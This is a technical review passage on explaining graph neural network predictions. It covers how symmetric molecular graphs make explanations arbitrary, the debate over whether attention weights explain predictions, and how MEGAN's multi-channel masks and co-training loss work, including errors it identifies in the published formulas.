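The group theory that Xu and colleagues use goes back to Curie's principle, and they do not claim it as new. *Symmetry Breaking and Equivariant Neural Networks* (Kaba and Ravanbakhsh, 2023) states the principle for neural networks, saying that the output of an equivariant function has at least the symmetries of its input. Xu and colleagues apply this to the choice of an explanation and measure the consequences.

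In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a related theorem for correlated features. If two features carry much the same information, retraining the model from another random seed can reverse their order of importance up to half the time. No ranking can then be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete at once. Their proof requires several good models that disagree, whereas the two nitro groups are tied within one trained model. The remedy is still similar, since they average the scores over many models and report symmetric features as tied.

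### Two ways out

One way to avoid the arbitrary choice is to give up minimality and report the whole orbit of the explanation, which here means both nitro groups. Every copy has to be included. In 1,3,5-trinitrobenzene, highlighting two of the three interchangeable nitro groups would be just as arbitrary as highlighting one. The combined set is guaranteed to be sufficient only if adding more of the graph to a sufficient explanation never changes the prediction. This condition can fail when the added part contains evidence against the prediction.

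The other option is to report each nitro group as a separate explanation. Each explanation covers only one group, but the list as a whole preserves the symmetry between them. *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets* (2024) makes the same point about neural networks in general, that a function returning a set of outputs can be equivariant even when the individual outputs break the symmetry. Xu and colleagues also allow a probability distribution over the copies, such as one half for each group. Both kinds of output need new evaluation methods, because current scores for fidelity, sparsity and agreement with ground truth are computed from a single mask.

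Kaba and Ravanbakhsh propose relaxing neutrality instead, so that a network can return any one of the equivalent outputs. This suits problems that need one solution, such as finding a shortest path when several are equally short, but for an explanation it brings back the arbitrary choice.

Once the automorphisms are known, listing the copies takes no further search or runs of the model, but the list leaves out any explanation that is not a copy. For example, GraphXAI's version of MUTAG counts both NH₂ and NO₂ groups as reasons for mutagenicity. The two groups are not interchangeable, so applying an automorphism to one cannot produce the other.

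### How common symmetric graphs are

Xu and colleagues computed the automorphisms of six datasets exactly, treating two nodes as alike only if all their features matched.

| Dataset | Symmetric cases | Type of graph |
|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 100.0% | Molecules |
| Mutagenicity | 93.4% | Molecules |
| PROTEINS | 88.4% | Proteins |
| BBBP | 70.0% | Molecules |
| Tree-Grid | 44.0% | Synthetic |
| Tree-Cycles | 38.7% | Synthetic |

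Mutagenicity, the set of 4,337 molecules that Ying and colleagues used for GNNExplainer, is often confused with MUTAG, which has 188 molecules. In the two synthetic datasets, each prediction is about a single node. An automorphism that moves that node relates the predictions for two different nodes, so the count includes only automorphisms that leave the node in place and move other nodes close enough to affect its prediction.

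The percentages include graphs with only very small symmetries. MUTAG reaches 100 percent because all its molecules contain a nitro group, and the two oxygens of a nitro group are interchangeable for a model that ignores bond types. Only 25 of the 188 molecules have two nitro groups that an automorphism swaps. Kim and colleagues, whose definition requires automorphisms to preserve bond types, found symmetry in just over half of the molecules in the ZINC250k dataset.

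Xu and colleagues present their figures as evidence against the view that symmetric inputs are negligible, which they attribute to Kaba and Ravanbakhsh. The attribution is not quite fair, because Kaba and Ravanbakhsh prove that symmetric inputs have measure zero among continuous inputs but add that the result does not apply to discrete domains such as graphs.

Some popular benchmarks contain less symmetry than they could. The house-shaped motif has one symmetry, which swaps its left and right sides. The standard generator attaches the house to the rest of the graph through a node that this swap moves, which breaks the symmetry. Xu and colleagues preserved the symmetry by attaching the house through the top of the roof instead.

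### How often explainers show only one copy

For the main experiments, Xu and colleagues trained three-layer graph convolutional networks and explained their predictions with standard tools. On the 25 MUTAG molecules with two interchangeable nitro groups, they counted how often exactly one of the groups appeared among the top k edges. Saliency, the simplest of the three explainers below, scores edges by the gradient of the output.

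| Explainer | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 8 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Saliency | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| GNNExplainer | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

Ying and colleagues used ten edges for molecules. At that size, Integrated Gradients and GNNExplainer each showed only one of the two groups in 6 of 25 cases, or 24.0 percent, and Saliency did so in 12.0 percent. The 95 percent interval around 24.0 percent is wide, from 11.5 to 43.4, because there were so few molecules. The counts are lower for small k partly because most reports then contain neither group.

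Whenever an explanation included only one of the two groups, swapping it for the other left the model's output the same within a small tolerance. Integrated Gradients and Saliency had given both groups equal total scores, so the difference came entirely from the software cutting the ranking at k, but GNNExplainer often gave the two groups different scores.

The experiment also covered a graph attention network and a graph isomorphism network, both trained on MUTAG. The gradient-based explainers again gave interchangeable edges equal scores, apart from rounding, and showed only one of the two nitro groups in 4.8 to 36.7 percent of cases. The result supports the argument that attention cannot break the symmetry. Xu and colleagues report the range only for the two networks combined, so it does not show whether attention makes one-sided reports more or less common.

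Xu and colleagues also checked their theory on 21,298 combinations of a graph, an explainer and a value of k. For each, they determined whether the reported edges split an orbit, then applied the automorphisms to those edges and ran the model on the original and rearranged selections. The results matched the theory every time, including in all 6,768 cases from the attention and isomorphism networks. Since the proof already implies this result, the check mainly rules out software errors and unexpected effects in the trained models. A computer has also verified the combinatorial core of the proof in the language Lean.

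Arbitrary choices can also affect reproducibility. When Xu and colleagues shuffled the order of the edge list, which does not change the graph, the reported edges changed for up to 10.6 percent of symmetric graphs and for none of the asymmetric ones.

### Ties that depend on what the model reads

Two parts may be interchangeable for the model but not in the data. Chemists usually draw a nitro group with one single and one double nitrogen-oxygen bond. A network that ignores bond types cannot tell the two oxygens apart, and on average 16.2 percent of the bonds in a MUTAG molecule belong to orbits that bond types would divide. (For the nitro group itself, the tie is harmless, because its two bonds are equivalent in reality and differ only in the drawing.)

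Giving a network the bond types can remove such ties. On MUTAG, a network with this information gave different vectors to 99.7 percent of the atom pairs that only bond types distinguish. The same network with a constant in place of the bond type separated none. But on Mutagenicity, the network with bond types separated only 13.9 percent of such pairs. Bond types vary less there, with 82.8 percent of bonds sharing one type, and training does not make a network use information that does not help with its task.

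Nodes with equal vectors can receive different scores, and only an automorphism between them guarantees a tie. In MUTAG, Xu and colleagues found 325 pairs of atoms that the convolutional network represented identically although no automorphism relates them. Integrated Gradients gave equal scores to only 20.0 percent of these pairs and Saliency to 57.9 percent, whereas both methods gave equal scores to all the pairs that an automorphism does relate. The gradient at an edge depends on every path through it, and those paths can differ even when the vectors at its ends are the same.

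### Reporting whole orbits

Xu and colleagues' remedy works on the output of any explainer that scores edges. It first computes the automorphisms and sorts the edges into orbits. For a prediction about a single node, it uses only the automorphisms that leave that node in place. It then ranks the orbits by their mean score and adds whole orbits to the report, highest first, until the report has at least k edges. The report also gives the number of orbits in the graph and the size of the largest, to alert the reader to the symmetry.

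For dinitrobenzene with the scores above and k = 5, the algorithm returns six edges, taking the four nitrogen-oxygen bonds first and then both carbon-nitrogen bonds. At k = 7 it returns ten, because the next orbit has four edges. Ranking by the mean also removes the accidental differences that GNNExplainer produces between interchangeable edges.

On MUTAG, the share of reports that split an orbit fell from 83.8 percent to zero. The computation took a median of 0.11 milliseconds per molecule, and the reports had 0.43 more edges on average. Deleting the reported edges lowered the model's raw score for the predicted class by 5.14, compared with 5.13 for the ordinary reports, so the explanations were about as necessary as before.

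The algorithm takes the first option and returns one combined highlight. A reader who wants to know whether a single nitro group is enough for the prediction needs to see each copy separately, with its own test of sufficiency.

### Limits of the evidence

The graphs in these experiments mostly have a few dozen nodes, and the networks have at most three layers. Xu and colleagues trained each network from a single random seed and did not test graph transformers. The proof does not depend on the size of the network, but the measured rates might.

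Symmetry also explains very little of the variation between GNNExplainer runs with different random seeds. Among pairs of runs with different results, only 0.4 percent differed by a switch between interchangeable parts. A choice can be stable and still be arbitrary. Xu and colleagues measured the overlap between repeated reports on a scale from 0 to 1. Breaking ties by position in the edge list scored 1 because it makes the same arbitrary choice every time, while choosing at random among the copies scored 0.80.

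## A graph attention network with several explanation channels

A network needs several masks to give several explanations for one prediction. In a graph attention network, each attention head assigns its own weights to the edges, but ordinary heads do not work as separate explanations, and researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain predictions at all. MEGAN assigns each head to an explanation channel and uses the resulting masks to compute the prediction.

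### Why attention heads are not separate explanations

Ordinary training doesn't make the heads differ, because the loss measures only prediction error and doesn't penalize two heads for weighting every edge identically. Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, trained three-layer graph attention networks with four heads per layer on three citation networks of scientific papers. They then kept only one head in each layer, tried different combinations, and measured how well the attention weights correlated with each edge's effect on the output. The correlations had a standard deviation of at most 0.0003 across the combinations, so they conclude that the heads probably have similar attention scores.

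That evidence is indirect, since heads with different weights could also produce similar correlations. *Exploring Sparsity in Graph Transformers* (2023) compares the heads directly by measuring the distances between all 16 heads of a four-layer graph transformer, and concludes that some are redundant enough to remove. However, graph transformers usually compute attention between all pairs of nodes, not just neighbours, so the result may not hold for graph attention networks.

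Even when heads differ, the next layer mixes their outputs. In the earlier acetamide example, two heads gave the central carbon the values 1.22 and −1.15. Every head in the next layer receives both numbers, or their average, so its output depends on both earlier heads. The heads are also numbered arbitrarily. Head 1 in the first layer has no special connection to head 1 in the second, so there is no obvious way to combine one head from each layer into an explanation.

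The weights are hard to compare across a graph, because softmax normalises each edge's score only against those of the other edges into the same node. If the scores around the central carbon were 12, 11 and 10 instead of 2, 1 and 0, the weights would still be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A weight of 0.5 is average for a node with two neighbours but twice the average for a node with four. Ranking all the edges of a molecule by attention weight therefore tends to place edges into atoms with few neighbours higher.

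### The dispute over attention as explanation

The best-known debate about attention as explanation concerns text classifiers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied models that read a text in both directions with a recurrent network, then average the resulting word vectors using attention weights. They argued that attention weights that explain a prediction should agree with other measures of importance, and that changing those weights should change the prediction.

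Neither held consistently. On IMDB film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and gradients averaged 0.37, compared with about 0.65 for a simpler model that processes each word separately. Jain and Wallace suspect the recurrent network is responsible for the lower correlation, because each word's vector can contain information from all the other words. Message passing mixes information from neighbouring nodes in a similar way.

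For the second test, they kept the rest of the model fixed and searched for attention weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the output by at most 0.01. They often found almost completely different weights. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste" and the altered weights emphasised "was", but the output was 0.01 both times. The main exception was medical records that the model classified as showing diabetes. A few words in these records are strong indicators, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

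Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a model learns the parameters that produce its attention weights together with all its other parameters, so changing the weights by hand, separately for each text, does not show that any model would produce them. They therefore trained complete models and found that these could copy the original predictions while using different attention weights, although the weights could not differ as much as the hand-made ones without affecting the predictions. On IMDB, one such model had an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original.

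But the alternative weights were less informative. Wiegreffe and Pinter used fixed attention weights to guide a simple network that processes each word separately. On IMDB, this network had an F1 score of 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and only 0.700 with weights from a model trained to differ. On the other three datasets, the alternative weights did much worse than the original ones on two and equally well on the third.

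They also objected to the idea that an explanation has to be unique. They wrote that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", so finding a second set of weights for the same prediction does not make the first explanation false. Jain and Wallace had partly anticipated this objection. They wrote that a model should highlight all plausible explanations for a prediction, but acknowledged that others may be satisfied with one sufficient explanation.

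In the molecule where either motif A or motif B is enough for the prediction, moving attention from A to B might leave the output at 0.95. Under Jain and Wallace's second test, this would count against attention, even though both motifs are sufficient explanations. The output would also stay the same if attention made no difference to the model, so an unchanged prediction cannot distinguish redundant evidence from irrelevant attention. Training the model with equal attention weights throughout, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did, helps to tell the two apart. On one set of news articles, this lowered the F1 score only from 0.964 to 0.960, so they excluded that dataset as a test of whether attention explains predictions.

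### What attention shows in graph networks

Earlier studies that used attention to explain graph networks mostly averaged each edge's weights over all layers and heads. Shin and colleagues argue that this ignores what happens to a message after it crosses the edge. For a prediction about one node, they follow every path from the edge to that node, multiply the edge's weight by all later weights on the path, and add up the results.

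In one of their examples, an edge into the target node has a weight of 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second. The second-layer message reaches the target directly and contributes 0.25. The first-layer message arrives one layer early, so it then passes through the target's connection to itself, which has a weight of 0.25, and contributes 0.9 × 0.25, or 0.225. The total is 0.475, while the simple average of the edge's two weights is 0.575.

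To test both methods, they set an edge's pre-softmax score to zero and recorded how the prediction changed. The table gives results for two-layer networks with one head on Cora, one of the citation datasets. The first row is the correlation between an edge's importance and the drop in the predicted probability. The second row measures how well importance identifies the edges that change the predicted class when their score is set to zero, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

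| Measure | Original design, paths | Original design, average | GATv2, paths | GATv2, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in probability | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Change of class | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.62 |

Following the paths makes attention much more informative, but in GATv2, the version MEGAN uses, attention is still a poor guide to the size of an edge's effect. Shin and colleagues attribute the difference between GATv2 and the original design to the original's fixed ranking of neighbours, which makes its weights more predictable. The test also has a weakness, because setting an edge's score to zero does not always reduce its attention. The second carbon in the acetamide example already had a score of zero, so the test would change nothing there, and an edge with a negative score would gain weight.

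Following paths also worked better than averaging for predictions about whole graphs. On MUTAG, the path method scored 0.87 at identifying edges that change the class, while the average scored 0.47, slightly worse than chance. On a dataset of contacts between people in a hospital, the difference was small, 0.60 against 0.57.

Training also affects how well attention explains a prediction. *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) adds a term to the loss that concentrates attention on fewer neighbours. Of the three explanation methods compared, GNNExplainer was the most faithful without this term, and attention was the most faithful with it. *Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) proposes a more stable version of attention weights, on the grounds that an explanation has to be stable to be faithful.

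These results suggest that the answer for graph networks depends on how the weights are combined and how the network is trained. However, they concern the quality of one set of edge scores, not how to obtain several different explanations.

### How MEGAN computes its masks

MEGAN has L attention layers and K explanation channels. Each layer has K GATv2 heads, and head k belongs to channel k in every layer. In an ordinary graph attention network, heads with the same number in different layers have no such connection. Teufel and colleagues describe the computation in the following steps, given here in simplified notation.

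**Node vectors.** Each head computes a new vector for every node, and the layer averages the vectors from its K heads. All the heads in the next layer receive this average:

hᵢ(l) = (1/K) Σₖ hᵢ(l, k)

Here hᵢ(l, k) is the vector that head k in layer l computes for node i.

**Edge masks.** Each head also computes a score for every edge, as in any GATv2 layer. Softmax turns these scores into the weights for message passing, but the edge mask uses the scores from before softmax, also called logits. For each channel, MEGAN adds an edge's scores over all layers and applies the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1:

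Eₖ(i, j) = σ( Σₗ e(i, j, l, k) )

The sigmoid treats each edge separately, unlike softmax, so the edges around a node can all have high values or all have low ones.

**Pooling to nodes.** For each channel, the network combines the mask values of the edges at node i into one number, Pₖ(i). The paper compares this to the aggregation step of message passing but does not specify a function. The example below uses the mean because the paper places the result between 0 and 1.

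**Node masks.** A small neural network takes each node's final vector and computes K numbers between 0 and 1, written Dₖ(i). Multiplying them by the pooled edge values gives the node masks:

Vₖ(i) = Dₖ(i) × Pₖ(i)

A node therefore has a high value in a channel only if both factors are high. The paper's formula also has a third factor, which is normally 1 and can be set to 0 to switch off a channel for testing.

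**Prediction.** Each channel takes a weighted sum of the final node vectors, with its node mask as the weights. The network joins the K sums end to end, and an ordinary neural network maps the result to the prediction y:

gₖ = Σᵢ Vₖ(i) hᵢ(L)

y = MLP( g₁ ‖ g₂ ‖ … ‖ g_K )

In Teufel and colleagues' code, the model returns the prediction, the node masks and the edge masks together.

The prediction depends on the masks, so training on the labels also trains the masks. *Mitigating Molecular Aggregation in Drug Discovery with Predictive Insights from Explainable AI* (2023), which uses MEGAN to study how drug molecules clump together, points to this additional training signal. This signal is a reason not to apply Shin and colleagues' poor results for averaged attention directly to MEGAN. Like their average, MEGAN's sum over layers ignores the paths of messages, but their average played no part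 in their networks' predictions.

### A two-channel example

Suppose a MEGAN model with two layers and two channels predicts the solubility of acetamide, the four-node graph from the earlier example. Channel 1 is meant for parts of the molecule that lower the predicted solubility, and channel 2 for parts that raise it. The numbers are invented, and both directions of a bond have the same scores.

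| Bond from the central carbon to | Channel 1 scores | Channel 1 mask | Channel 2 scores | Channel 2 mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | −1.5, −1.5 | 0.05 | 2, 1 | 0.95 |
| Nitrogen | −1, −1 | 0.12 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.73 |
| Second carbon | 1, 1 | 0.88 | −1, −1 | 0.12 |

For the bond to the oxygen, the scores in channel 2 add up to 3, and σ(3) is 0.95. Softmax could not have given this contrast between the channels, because the edge into the oxygen always has a softmax weight of 1.

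Let each node's final vector be a single number. If head 1 gives the oxygen a value of 1 and head 2 gives it 3, both channels use the average, 2. The next table lists the averages for all four atoms. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for channel 1 and the second is for channel 2.

| Atom | Final value | Pooled edge values P | Network output D | Node masks V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 2 | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.01, 0.86 |
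| Nitrogen | 2 | 0.12, 0.73 | 0.5, 0.8 | 0.06, 0.58 |
| Second carbon | 1 | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.79, 0.06 |
| Central carbon | 1 | 0.35, 0.60 | 0.4, 0.5 | 0.14, 0.30 |

The weighted sums are:

g₁ = 0.01 × 2 + 0.06 × 2 + 0.79 × 1 + 0.14 × 1 = 1.07

g₂ = 0.86 × 2 + 0.58 × 2 + 0.06 × 1 + 0.30 × 1 = 3.24

If the last network computes g₂ − g₁, the prediction is 2.17. Channel 1 highlights the second carbon, and channel 2 highlights the oxygen and nitrogen.

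An atom's contribution to the prediction depends on its node's vector and on the last network as well as on the mask, so the mask values alone do not measure it. The second carbon has a mask value of 0.79 in channel 1, higher than the nitrogen's 0.58 in channel 2, but the carbon changes the prediction by 0.79 and the nitrogen changes it by 1.16.

The architecture also does not make channel 1 negative. If the last network computed g₁ + g₂, the masks would be the same but both channels would raise the prediction. Teufel and colleagues add a loss, called explanation co-training, to steer each channel towards its intended meaning.

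### An error in the stated dimensions

Teufel and colleagues give the wrong size for the node vectors in the revised 2023 paper. Just before the equation for the average over the heads, they state that the result has N × K numbers per node. But if each head produces N numbers per node, the average also has N. The version in the 2023 conference proceedings has the same error.

The size of N × K given for the node vectors is probably left over from the 2022 workshop paper, where Teufel and colleagues got that many numbers per node by joining the heads' vectors end to end instead of averaging them. With nine numbers per head and two channels, joining gives 18 numbers per node and 36 for the whole graph, because each channel sums the 18-number vectors separately. Averaging gives nine per node and 18 for the graph. The revised paper changes the stated size of the graph's vector to match averaging,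 but apparently not that of the node vectors.

The mask formulas are the same in both versions. But joining keeps each head's numbers separate for the next layer, whereas averaging can cancel differences between the heads, as it did with the values 1.22 and −1.15.

### What the channels can express

Many explainers produce one mask per output, so a model that predicts a single number gets a single mask. In MEGAN, the number of channels, K, is a setting that does not depend on the number of outputs. A model that predicts only solubility can therefore have one channel for the parts of a molecule that lower the value and another for the parts that raise it. Teufel and colleagues define lowering and raising relative to a reference value, usually the average in the training data.

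A single mask can show polarity if its scores are signed. According to the workshop paper, some gradient-based methods give each node a positive or negative score. Attention-based explanations usually have values between 0 and 1, so they need another way to show the direction of an effect. Separate channels have an advantage over a single signed score because the same atom can appear in both. If an atom's vector contributes +2 through one channel and −2 through the other, its signed total would be zero and the atom would look irrelevant.

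The architecture could also have five channels for a single regression value, but the published training method gives them no meaning because it uses two channels for regression and one per class for classification. Without such training, several channels can have identical masks, just as ordinary attention heads can have identical weights.

Each channel has its own mask, but all K weighted sums use the same node vectors, so changing a node's vector to suit one channel changes the input to the others. *Global Concept Explanations for Graphs by Contrastive Learning* (Teufel and Friederich, 2024) describes the channels as strongly coupled for this reason. Its extended model, MEGAN2, passes each channel's sum through a separate small network before making the prediction.

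Node vectors also contain information from elsewhere in the graph. After two layers, the vector of each atom in acetamide can depend on all four atoms. The oxygen's high value in channel 2 shows that the network uses the vector at the oxygen, but some of the information in that vector may come from the second carbon. Low edge values do not stop this information from spreading, because message passing uses the softmax weights, not the edge masks. A MEGAN mask therefore shows where the network collects information for the prediction, but that information may have come from other nodes.

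### Redundant motifs in the same channel

Having one positive and one negative channel does not separate alternative explanations. If motifs A and B both raise the prediction, both belong in the positive channel, and the mask does not show whether either motif alone would be enough for the prediction.

Suppose each motif adds 1 to the positive channel's sum, so the sum is 1 with one motif and 2 with both. The final network can use these sums to follow any of the three rules compared earlier, in which either motif is enough, both are needed, or each adds a fixed amount. The masks can be exactly the same in all three cases because the final network determines the rule.

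The channel may also highlight only one of the motifs, because MEGAN's training penalises the size of the node masks, which can have the same effect as the size penalties described earlier. Readers cannot tell from the mask whether this has happened.

More channels could in principle help because different heads can score A and B differently. But the published training method does not reward the network for putting two motifs of the same polarity into separate channels. Extra channels also cannot separate interchangeable copies, such as the two nitro groups in dinitrobenzene.

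Teufel and Friederich separate motifs within a channel after training. They take the channel's vector for each graph in a dataset and group similar vectors into clusters, so each cluster should contain graphs with similar highlighted parts. To encourage this, MEGAN2 has an extra training term that brings the vectors of such graphs closer together. For each cluster, they report the average change in the prediction when the channel is switched off.

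In a synthetic dataset where one blue motif contributed −1 and another −2, the method found clusters for each motif with average effects of −1.1 and −2. It also found a cluster of graphs containing both motifs, with an effect of −3, which is correct because the contributions add up.

The same comparison could reveal redundant evidence, although Teufel and Friederich do not use it that way. In a molecule with both A and B, switching off the positive channel lowers the output from 0.95 to 0.05, whichever of the three rules the model follows. In a molecule with only A, it lowers the output by 0.90 if either motif is enough, by 0.45 if the contributions add up, and not at all if both are necessary. The clusters can show which rule the model has learned only if the motifs also occur separately in the dataset.

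## Training the channels to carry different evidence

MEGAN's architecture gives each channel its own mask but doesn't determine what kind of evidence the channel carries. In the 2022 workshop paper, Teufel and colleagues trained a two-channel model 50 times on RbMotifs, a synthetic dataset in which motifs that are mostly red raise a graph's target value and motifs that are mostly blue lower it. Without further guidance, the model generally found the right motifs but often put them in the wrong channels, a problem they address with explanation co-training.

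### The co-training loss

For each channel k, MEGAN adds up the node mask over the whole graph:

sₖ = Σᵢ Vₖ(i)

During co-training, this sum has to approximate the target without the node vectors or the final network. Teufel and colleagues compare the task to counting subgraphs, since a channel can solve it only by highlighting more nodes when the graph contains more of its kind of evidence.

For regression, let r be the reference value. Channel 1 trains only on graphs with a target y below r, and channel 2 only on graphs above it. With d for the distance between y and r, the loss for one graph is

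L_exp = (s₁ − d)² if y < r

L_exp = (s₂ − d)² if y > r

averaged over the batch and halved. (The published formula has a different target, discussed below.)

The README for Teufel and colleagues' package has an example with targets between −3 and 3, a reference of 0 and a multiplier of 5. A scaling step in kgcnn, a graph network library, divides each target's distance from the reference by half the target range and multiplies the result by 5, so that a sum of mask values can match it. A graph with a target of −1.8 then has a scaled distance of 5 × 1.8 / 3 = 3.

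| Target y | Scaled distance d | Channel 1 sum should be | Channel 2 sum should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.8 | 3 | 3 | anything |
| 0.6 | 1 | anything | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | anything | anything |

If channel 1's mask sums to 2.2 for the first graph, co-training increases it. It does nothing to channel 2, whatever that channel highlights.

For classification, there is one channel per class, and every graph trains every channel:

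L_exp = (1/C) Σ꜀ BCE(y꜀, p꜀)

Here C is the number of classes, y꜀ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p). The paper uses the mask sum s꜀ as p꜀, but a sum can exceed 1 and cross-entropy requires a probability. In kgcnn, p꜀ = σ(s꜀ − m), where m is 10 by default, so p꜀ exceeds 0.5 only when the sum exceeds m.

The total loss combines three terms:

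L = L_pred + γ L_exp + β L_sparsity

L_pred is the ordinary prediction error, and L_sparsity penalises the size of the node masks. The weights γ and β are hyperparameters (the 2024 paper on concept explanations swaps the two letters).

### An error in the printed regression loss

Both the workshop paper and Teufel and colleagues' 2023 proceedings paper print the squared terms as (s₁ − r − y)² and (s₂ − r − y)². Each channel's sum would have to match r + y instead of the distance between r and y. For the graph with a target of −1.8 and a reference of 0, channel 1, the negative channel, would have to sum to −1.8. Mask values cannot be negative, so the closest possible sum is zero. The loss would therefore train the negative channel to be empty on the graphs it is supposed to explain.

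The formula also fails above the reference. With r = 2 and y = 3, channel 2 would have to sum to 5, although the distance between r and y is 1. Missing brackets would explain the error only below the reference, where s₁ − (r − y) gives the right target. Above the reference, the same change gives channel 2 a negative target.

The code in kgcnn uses the absolute distance, which works on both sides of the reference value, and the absolute error instead of the squared error. This may not be the code used for the published experiments, but the authors' own package has the same settings for the range, reference and multiplier. They almost certainly meant the absolute distance.

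When co-training is on, the kgcnn version overwrites the main prediction with the channel sums and returns them with the masks. Anyone who uses this version should check whether the model is returning the main prediction or the channel sums.

### What the sums leave undetermined

The co-training target is a graph's net value, not the amount of evidence of each kind. If two motifs contribute +3 and −2, as in the earlier example, the target is +1. With a reference of 0, the graph trains only the positive channel, towards a distance of 1 instead of 3. This graph provides no co-training for the negative motif, so channel 1 has to learn that motif from other graphs, where it occurs without stronger opposing evidence.

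A motif that lowers the target may never occur in a graph whose target is below the reference. If a motif that contributes −1 always occurs with one that contributes +3, every graph containing it has a target above the reference, and only the positive channel trains on those graphs. Teufel and Friederich describe the general limitation that co-training can recognise a structure as negative evidence only if it is more common in graphs with low targets. The choice of reference matters for the same reason, and the kgcnn documentation warns that different references produce different explanations.

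The loss also does not involve the final network, so the final network can use a channel's vector differently even when the channel fits its co-training targets perfectly. A separate test is needed to check whether the negative channel lowers the prediction.

### Redundant motifs and the sparsity penalty

Even with co-training, a mask may show only one of two redundant motifs. Suppose a molecule belongs to a class if it contains motif A or motif B, and the molecule being explained contains both. Each motif has five atoms, the threshold m is 2, and the sparsity penalty is 0.1 times the mask sum. Highlighting only A gives a mask sum of 5, a cross-entropy of 0.05 and a penalty of 0.5, for a total loss of 0.55. Highlighting both gives a mask sum of 10, a cross-entropy close to zero and a penalty of 1, for a total loss of about 1.00. Dropping B therefore lowers the loss, because it reduces the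 penalty by more than it raises the cross-entropy.

In regression, the motifs' contributions add up. Suppose that, after scaling, each motif adds 4 to the distance from the reference, so the positive channel has to sum to 8. With the absolute error, highlighting both motifs at 0.8 per atom gives a loss of 0.8, all of it from the penalty. If the channel drops B, the sum is at most 5, even with A fully highlighted, and the loss is 3 + 0.5 = 3.5. This makes the channel less likely to drop a motif, but it still could if the other motif were large enough to make up the missing amount by itself.

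The distance between the motifs also affects whether a network can drop B. It should drop B only in molecules that also contain A, but an atom's mask value depends only on atoms within as many steps as the network has layers. If A is further away than that, B's atoms get the same mask values as in a molecule with B alone, where the channel needs those atoms.

Masks can also omit motifs when training includes no sparsity penalty. In the workshop paper, a single-channel MEGAN trained with β = 0 and no co-training usually highlighted only one motif in graphs that contained both a red and a blue motif. GNNExplainer did the same.

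### Leakage and swapped channels

Teufel and colleagues report two rare failures that occurred even with reasonable values of γ. In explanation leakage, evidence that belongs in one channel also appears faintly in the other. In explanation flipping, the two channels swap roles. Teufel and colleagues attribute flipping to particularly unfavourable starting values.

The losses help explain the leakage. In regression, the co-training loss does not constrain the positive channel for a graph below the reference, so only the sparsity penalty discourages a faint copy of the negative evidence there. In classification, the wrong channels have a target of zero, but the threshold keeps the loss from small errors very low. With kgcnn's default threshold of 10, a wrong channel can sum to 5, equivalent to five fully highlighted atoms, and still add less than 0.01 to the cross-entropy.

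Accurate predictions do not show that the channels have separated. For one of 50 models trained to predict solubility, the workshop paper shows three molecules with fairly accurate predictions but very similar masks in both channels. In another run, the prediction for one molecule had a relatively large error. The negative channel was strongly active and the positive one only weakly, even though the molecule has many oxygen and nitrogen groups that should raise solubility.

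### Training on reference explanations

If the correct masks are known for the training graphs, the network can learn them directly. This is called explanation supervision. The loss then includes the difference between each mask and its reference:

L = L_pred + ℓ(V, V*) + ℓ(E, E*)

V* and E* are the reference node and edge masks, and ℓ is any suitable measure of error. MEGAN returns its masks as ordinary outputs, so users can apply a loss to them as they would to the prediction.

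For RbMotifs, Teufel and colleagues put all blue motifs in the first reference mask and all red ones in the second. The supervised model reproduced these masks almost perfectly without co-training, and its predictions were about as accurate as those of the other two-channel models. Supervision also made the single-channel model's mask show both opposing motifs, correcting the omission described above.

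GNES (Gao and colleagues, 2021), an earlier method for graphs, supervises the masks of Grad-CAM, a gradient-based explainer. According to Teufel and colleagues, the number of masks in GNES depends on the prediction task, so a model that predicts one number could not learn separate positive and negative masks.

Supervision could in principle teach MEGAN to show alternative explanations separately, with motif A in one reference mask and motif B in another. This would not work for interchangeable copies, which must have equal values in every mask. The main obstacle is finding reference masks. Synthetic graphs have them, but a property such as solubility has no exact ones, and people's expectations may not match what the model uses. A network trained on masks based on those expectations may learn to produce the expected explanation while basing its prediction partly on something else.

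### The 2024 extension for concepts

Teufel and Friederich's MEGAN2 keeps co-training and adds a contrastive loss, the term that makes its clusters of similar highlighted parts easier to find. For each graph and channel, the model computes a vector z of length 1. It then computes a second version, z⁺, after changing the mask slightly. It turns the mask into zeros and ones, removes the nodes outside it from the pooling, and adds random noise to the mask values. The vectors of all other graphs in the batch serve as negative examples z_b:

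L_contr = −log[ exp(z · z⁺/τ) / (exp(z · z⁺/τ) + Σ_b exp(z · z_b/τ)) ]

The setting τ controls how strongly differences in similarity count. The loss is small if z is close to z⁺ and far from the negatives. The total loss becomes

L = L_pred + γ L_exp + β L_sparsity + μ L_contr

On RbMotifs, the method found an average of 18.6 clusters with MEGAN2 and 7.8 with the original model, using the same clustering settings. The two models were about equally accurate. RbMotifs has only four motifs, and several clusters represented the same combination, so more clusters are not necessarily better. On another synthetic dataset with two motifs, the method returned 14 clusters.

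The choice of negatives may contribute to this redundancy, because a negative can be another graph in the batch that contains the same motif. Suppose τ is 0.5, z · z⁺ is 0.9, and the two negatives have similarities of 0.1 and −0.2. The loss is 0.27. If the first negative has the same motif and a similarity of 0.9, the loss rises to 0.75, and training pushes the representations of the two matching graphs apart.

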